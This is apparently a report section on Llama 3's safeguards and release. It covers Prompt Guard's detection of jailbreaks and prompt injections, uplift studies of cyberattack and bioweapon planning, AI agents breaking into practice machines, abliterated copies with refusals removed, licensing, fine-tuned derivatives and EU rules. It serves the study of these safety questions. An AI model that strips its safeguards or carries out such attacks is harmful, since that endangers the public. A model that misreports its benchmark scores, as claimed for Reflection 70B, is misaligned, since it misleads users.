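Llama Guard checks for harmful subjects. Meta released Prompt Guard, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, to detect attempts to manipulate a model, whatever the subject. It detects jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to override the model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf. In tests on data unlike its training examples, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught only 71.4% of prompt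 injections, which Wan and colleagues considered the largest realistic security risk for applications built on language models.

Code Shield scans the code a model writes for known security weaknesses, usually in less than a tenth of a second. When people checked a sample by hand, 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, and it found 79% of the insecure code. Neither tool removes the need for ordinary precautions, such as running a model's code in an isolated environment.

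### Outside tests and successors

Researchers outside Meta have used Llama Guard 3 mainly as a baseline for newer filters. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), for example, includes it among 16 text filters for comparison. *Poly-Guard* (2025) shows why a filter's score under its maker's own policy may not hold elsewhere. Its tests use prompts and conversations based on the European Union's AI Act and score filters by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The original Llama Guard averaged 0.13 and Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.48, ahead of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail at 0.28. Llama Guard 2's scores on the 27 individual rules ranged from 0.05 to 0.82. Meta had trained it on a different list of hazards, from MLCommons. Llama Guard 3 follows the MLCommons list too, so it probably has some of the same gaps.

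Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. It has 12 billion parameters, handles both text and images, and comes from Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released the same month. Prompt Guard 2 is available with 22 million or 86 million parameters, and *BELLS-O* (2026) compares both sizes with other filters.

Llama Guard now has many rivals. *TRACE* (2026) compares Llama Guard 4 with filters built on open models from OpenAI and Alibaba, among others. Several of these filters explain their verdicts or accept a developer's own risk categories, but *TRACE* lists Llama Guard 4 as doing neither. One rival, from NVIDIA, is built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on more than 500,000 examples.

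### Testing for added danger

Before releasing the 405B model, Meta tested whether it would help people carry out attacks more effectively than they could with tools they already have, such as a search engine. This added help is called uplift.

For the cyberattack study, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 technical staff without it. Each had an hour to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then another hour to break into a different one using a search engine and the 405B model without safety filters. The researchers randomised which computer came first. They divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control, and checked the participants' reported progress against records of what they had typed.

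The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, a difference even more compatible with chance (p = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a computer in either hour. Even so, 22 of the 31 novices felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model.

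The study makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for this task, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first could have made it look more helpful, while tiredness or a meeting about to start could have made it look less helpful. Both computers were also among the easier ones on the training site, and an hour leaves little time to learn how to use an assistant well.

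*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that avoided the problem of order by giving AI to only half of its participants. The trial took place at the research institute RAND, with 157 people and the leading closed models of 2025. It also found mostly insignificant differences. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among more technical participants.

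RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can type commands and react to the results themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking. People had mostly failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot. A study of people chatting with a model is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do.

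Meta had also tested Llama 3 as an agent. It had the 70B model attack a Windows server in 20 runs and the 405B model in 23. The models found open ports and services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. These tests are better evidence about Llama 3 than the later success of much stronger models, but they give only a lower bound on what Llama 3 could do. Meta used a simple set-up without planning techniques or specialised tools, and Wan and colleagues point out that Google researchers had improved models' results on an earlier Meta security benchmark by up to 20 times with a better set-up.

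The chemical and biological study compared teams that used the internet with teams that also had Llama 3, which could search the web, consult hundreds of scientific papers and run code. Each team of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had little relevant skill, and others had some training and practical experience. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, chances of avoiding detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant improvement from using Llama 3, either overall or when it looked separately at each model size and at the chemical and biological scenarios.

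This design has clear strengths, since nobody did the task twice and the model had useful tools. Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed, but it published neither that number nor the size of the differences it found, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the main study could have missed. Meta also doesn't say whether the models could still refuse requests. If they could, the result is weaker evidence about a modified copy. Making a weapon also takes much more than a written plan, and the study could not show whether a model would help someone whose laboratory experiment had gone wrong.

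### Copies that no longer refuse

An abliterated model is a copy of a released model modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Researchers have found that this is possible with many released models, including Llama 3.

Such copies are common. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for versions with their safety training removed by any method. It found 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Llama models accounted for 52% of those with an identifiable Western base model, or roughly 30% of the total. New versions now start from Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, about as often as from Western ones.

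These figures are approximate and count repositories, not users. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a narrower count that also shows rapid growth, with more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions, because a model's label does not prove that the modification worked. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The original safety training had made a large difference, but it did not prevent all unsafe responses.

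Taking down a modified model does little once others have copied it. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account responsible for 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies remained in circulation.

### What the case for release rests on

These findings support an argument about open-weight models in general:

1. People who download a model can remove its trained refusals, or download a copy from which someone else has removed them.
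2. Llama Guard and similar filters protect only the services whose operators run them, and someone planning harm on their own computer will not.
3. Neither safeguard therefore restrains a determined person who has the weights.
4. The case that release is safe must then rest on what the model can do, not on what it refuses to do.

The safeguards still have value. Most people use a model without modifying it, often through a company's product, and both kinds of safeguard reduce harm in that use. Refusals can also slow an attacker down. In RAND's trial, half of the participants who had AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. But that trial used closed models, and with an open-weight model a person can avoid the delay by downloading a modified copy.

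Meta answered the fourth point by arguing that the relevant measure is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. Its studies found no significant added risk. If Llama 3 contributes little to an attack even without refusals, removing them makes little difference. The cyberattack study supports this best because it used an unfiltered model, but its sample was small, so its failure to find a significant effect does not show that there is none.

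The main objection is that nobody can recall model weights once they are released. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can restrict or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight or control. Meta tested the models with the tools of mid-2024, but the weights remain available to anyone who later finds a better way to use them. An irreversible release needs a larger margin of safety than a one-hour test on easy targets can provide.

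This objection is now weaker for Llama 3 itself, because much stronger open-weight models are available and someone looking for help with an attack has little reason to choose a model from 2024. But comparing a model with those already available is less reassuring when every developer does it, because the total risk can keep growing even if each release adds only a little. Wan and colleagues relied partly on this comparison when they judged the phishing risk of Llama 3. Using a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine alone, avoids this problem.

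Developers can also limit what a model knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the pre-training text prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it considers technical safeguards for such models immature overall. Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had, but further training on the missing material might.

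## What others may do with Llama 3: the licence, the fine-tunes and the European exclusion

Every copy of Llama 3 also comes with a licence. Its terms limit what a company or a university that publishes its work can build with the model, and in one case determine whether it may use the model at all.

### The licence

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models without paying, including in commercial products. Developers own the changes they make. They lose the licence if they break its terms, or if they sue anyone on the grounds that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

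A company needs separate permission from Meta, which Meta may refuse, to use a version of Llama 3 if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before that version came out. Only that month counts, so a start-up that later outgrows the limit keeps its rights to the version it has. The rule affects a handful of very large technology companies. It was already in the licence for Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023).

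Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama".

The April licence prohibited using Llama 3 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta deleted this clause for Llama 3.1 in July, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows. A developer can now use the 405B model to write training examples for an unrelated model and release that model, provided its name follows the licence's naming rule. Willison welcomed the change but observed that researchers had mostly been ignoring the ban.

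The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans crime, fraud and disinformation, as well as some lawful work, such as military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electric company, for example, may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Meta considers exceptions case by case, and in November 2024 it allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

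For the Llama 3.2 models released in September, Meta's policy included a ban on removing safety measures that was not in the April policy. Making an abliterated copy of one of these models therefore breaches the licence.

### Is it open source?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says Llama 3 is not open source. OSI's definition of open source, written for software, forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* finds that Llama 3 fails both points and does not give users the freedom to use a program for any purpose. It also objects that Meta has since excluded people in the European Union "without explanation". OSI had already made the first two objections to Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to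 some users under some conditions".

When the OSI published a separate definition for AI in October 2024, Meta responded publicly, telling The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that the older definitions did not cover the complexity of current models. Meta has a fair point about training data, which ordinary software doesn't have, but it did not answer the OSI's objections to the licence, because a ban on certain users or uses works the same way for a model as for a program. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its announcements. It answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that the models have "a bespoke commercial license", and does not call them open source.

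The dispute had little practical effect on most developers, because they had far fewer than 700 million users and did not plan to use the models to run critical infrastructure such as power grids.

### Four families of derivatives

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made Tülu 3 by taking Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 models and replacing Meta's post-training with its own. It published the data and code as well as the weights, so others could repeat the work (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It first fine-tuned the models on about 940,000 examples and then applied direct preference optimization, as Meta had. In a third stage, the models attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and received a reward only when they were right.

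The 8B model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from 76.2 after the first stage to 84.3 after the second and 87.6 after the third. Meta's 8B assistant scored 83.4 in the same evaluation, but it did better on MMLU, with 71.2 against 68.2. A non-profit could thus roughly match Meta's post-training, but it still depended on Meta for the far more expensive pre-training.

Nous Research built Hermes 3 to follow its operator's instructions closely and impose few views of its own. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of examples, compared with 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training. The 405B version scored slightly below Meta's on MMLU (85.0 against 86.1) and well below it on MMLU-Pro (54.1 against 63.5), but higher on AGIEval, a collection of admission and professional exams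 (61.8 against 58.6). People chose Hermes for its behaviour, which included fewer refusals. The Tülu team's safety tests reflect this difference, with the 70B Hermes scoring 57.9 and Meta's 70B assistant 76.5.

Nvidia built Nemotron from Meta's finished 70B assistant. It trained a reward model on human ratings and comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce answers that the reward model scored highly (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the assistant's score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, above GPT-4o's 79.3. Its answers also became about a quarter longer. Model judges tend to score long answers higher, so the jump is better evidence that Nvidia had found a way to raise the judge's scores than that a 70B model had overtaken GPT-4o.

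Nvidia later changed the network itself. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Bercovich, Levy and colleagues searched for parts of the 405B model that they could remove or shrink with little loss in performance, and cut it to 253B parameters, small enough to run on one server with eight H100s. They then trained it on worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and by reinforcement learning. It scored 76.0 on GPQA Diamond with reasoning switched on and 56.6 with it off, compared with about 51 for the original 405B.

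**DeepSeek's distillations.** A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. After training R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems with R1's working, and fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on them. It used no reinforcement learning on the small models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives these results, in which AIME is a competition for strong school mathematicians, MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH benchmark and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

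| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Eight months after GPT-4o came out, an 8B Llama model small enough for a gaming graphics card and trained on examples of R1's reasoning easily beat it at competition mathematics. The Llama weights explain only part of this result, since Qwen models of the same size or smaller did about as well after training on the same examples. The 8B model only matched GPT-4o on GPQA, which suggests that imitating R1's reasoning helped more with calculation than with scientific knowledge.

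Not everyone followed the rule that a derived model's name must begin with "Llama". The Allen Institute and Nvidia did, as in Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, but Nous Research and DeepSeek put the word later, in Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open model in the world. It was a fine-tune of a 70B Llama that had supposedly learned to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering, using synthetic examples from the company Glaive. Shumer reported 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on MATH and 99.2% on GSM8K, which would have put a small team's model ahead of Meta's 405B within weeks of its release.

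Others downloaded the weights and could not reproduce the scores. Artificial Analysis measured an MMLU score below that of the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private version, which did better, but nobody outside could tell which model they were using. Some users found signs that it was passing their prompts to Claude. In October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published new results, including a corrected MATH score of 70.8%, and attributed part of the discrepancy to a bug in the scoring code.

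The problem was easy to find because the weights were open, so anyone with enough GPUs could run the tests within a day or two. Outsiders could not check the private version this way.

### From Llama to Qwen

In its review of 2024, Meta counted more than 85,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face, five times as many as at the start of the year. Most are small variations or compressed copies, so the count is a better measure of how many people were tinkering with Llama than of how many useful models resulted.

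Developers have since moved to Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face's review in spring 2026 counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than for Google's and Meta's models combined. That count is not directly comparable with Meta's, because the total depends on whether it includes every model tagged with a family's name or only those with a declared parent. The shift towards Qwen is still clear, and it matches what 10a Labs found for uncensored models. Alibaba steadily released new models in many sizes, while Meta's open releases paused after Llama 4. Most of Alibaba's new models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user threshold or naming rule.

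### Three European problems

Accounts of Meta's troubles in Europe often run together three separate events.

Meta launched Meta AI, its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, in the United States in September 2023. The assistant reached the EU only in March 2025, at first as a text chat with fewer features.

In June 2024 Meta was about to start training its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025.

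The licence exclusion is narrower than either. In the acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, Meta states that rights to its multimodal models (those that accept images as well as text) "are not being granted to you" if you are domiciled in the EU or your company has its principal place of business there. End users of a product that contains the models are exempt. Combined with the answers in Meta's FAQ, the clause works out as follows:

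| Who | Position on the 11B and 90B vision models |
|---|---|
| A firm based in Berlin | May not run, modify or distribute them |
| That firm's customers | May use another company's product containing them, but the Berlin firm cannot build them one |
| A US firm selling in Berlin | May build a product on them and sell it there |
| The US firm's developers in its Berlin office | May use them for the firm's work, but not for their own projects |
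| A separate EU company owned by the US firm | May not take part in development or distribution |
| Anyone in Berlin using the text-only models | Has the same rights as anyone else |

The clause names only the EU, so a firm in London, Oslo or Zurich keeps its rights. It also appears in the policy for Llama 3.3, where it has no effect because that release is text-only. The Llama 4 policy, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, repeats the exclusion, and because all the Llama 4 models accept images, it denies EU developers rights to the whole generation.

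Hugging Face enforced the rule by blocking downloads from the EU, according to a notice that Durner quotes in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. The practical option for European developers who needed to process images was an open model from someone other than Meta.

### Meta's reasons and the replies

In July 2024, before releasing the models, Meta told Axios that it would withhold them from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the new AI Act. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* gives the same reason. Meta argued that it needed European data for its products to reflect the region's language and culture. It also said that it had told regulators of its plans months ahead and offered users a way to opt out. In September, Zuckerberg and the heads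 of other companies signed an open letter asking for quick and consistent decisions on what data they could use.

Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, had already replied to this argument in June. He said Meta could train on the posts of people who agreed to it but was choosing not to ask. The GDPR also applies in almost the same form in the United Kingdom, where Meta did release the models. Meta attributed the difference to EU regulators, who it said were taking much longer to interpret the law. That could justify caution about training, but it explains less well why a Berlin firm may not run a finished model when a Californian firm may run the same model for customers in Berlin.

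In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gave the regulators' substantive answer in an opinion on AI models. The board accepted that a company could in principle train on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", if it passed a case-by-case test. Meta cited the opinion when it resumed training in Europe. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the European exclusion, so either Meta had other reasons for it or one favourable opinion was not enough for Meta to drop it.

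### The AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Training the 405B model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, while training the 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

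The 90B vision model is probably below the threshold too. Meta's model card gives about 1.8 million GPU hours for adding vision to the 70B. If each hour involved as many operations as in the 70B's own training, this adds roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of about 7.9 × 10²⁴. Meta offered Europeans the one Llama 3 model above the threshold and withheld two below it, which supports its statement that the AI Act was not why it withheld them.

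Article 53 of the Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the EU's AI Office or for companies that build on the model, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, stresses that the exemption applies only if the weights, architecture and usage information are all public. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

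Llama 3 benefits little from the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The 405B is too large to qualify, and the licence is a problem for every size because the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list user thresholds among the restrictions that disqualify a licence, which is also the OSI's position. Because Meta released the models before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

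Under the same guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes all use of a model in the EU, including in other companies' products, responsibility passes to whoever brings the model into the EU. Meta's clause probably does not shift responsibility in this way, because it lets American firms sell products containing the vision models to Europeans.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice, which shows developers how to meet the AI Act's requirements. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance in other ways and could face closer scrutiny. The Act still applies to Meta, and fines under it can reach 3% of worldwide turnover (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering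 with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Meta has since become less reluctant to release models in Europe. Its Irish subsidiary gives 4/8/26 as the date the closed model Muse Spark entered the EU market, in the *Public Summary of Training Content* (Meta, 2026), which the Act requires. If the date is in American order, that is 8 April, the day of the model's general release. Muse Glimmer followed in August. It accepts images, as the withheld Llama models did, but Hugging Face (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which excludes no country and does not limit the number of users.

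Muse Spark Open, the larger model of October, is under Meta's own licence "with limited commercial terms", which allow many developers to use it for free. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions no European exclusion, and one of the model's hosts, Nebius, is Dutch. Kitson connects Meta's return to open weights with the exemption in Article 53. That is plausible for Glimmer, but Muse Spark Open's commercial terms may disqualify it from the exemption, just as the 700 million threshold disqualifies Llama 3.
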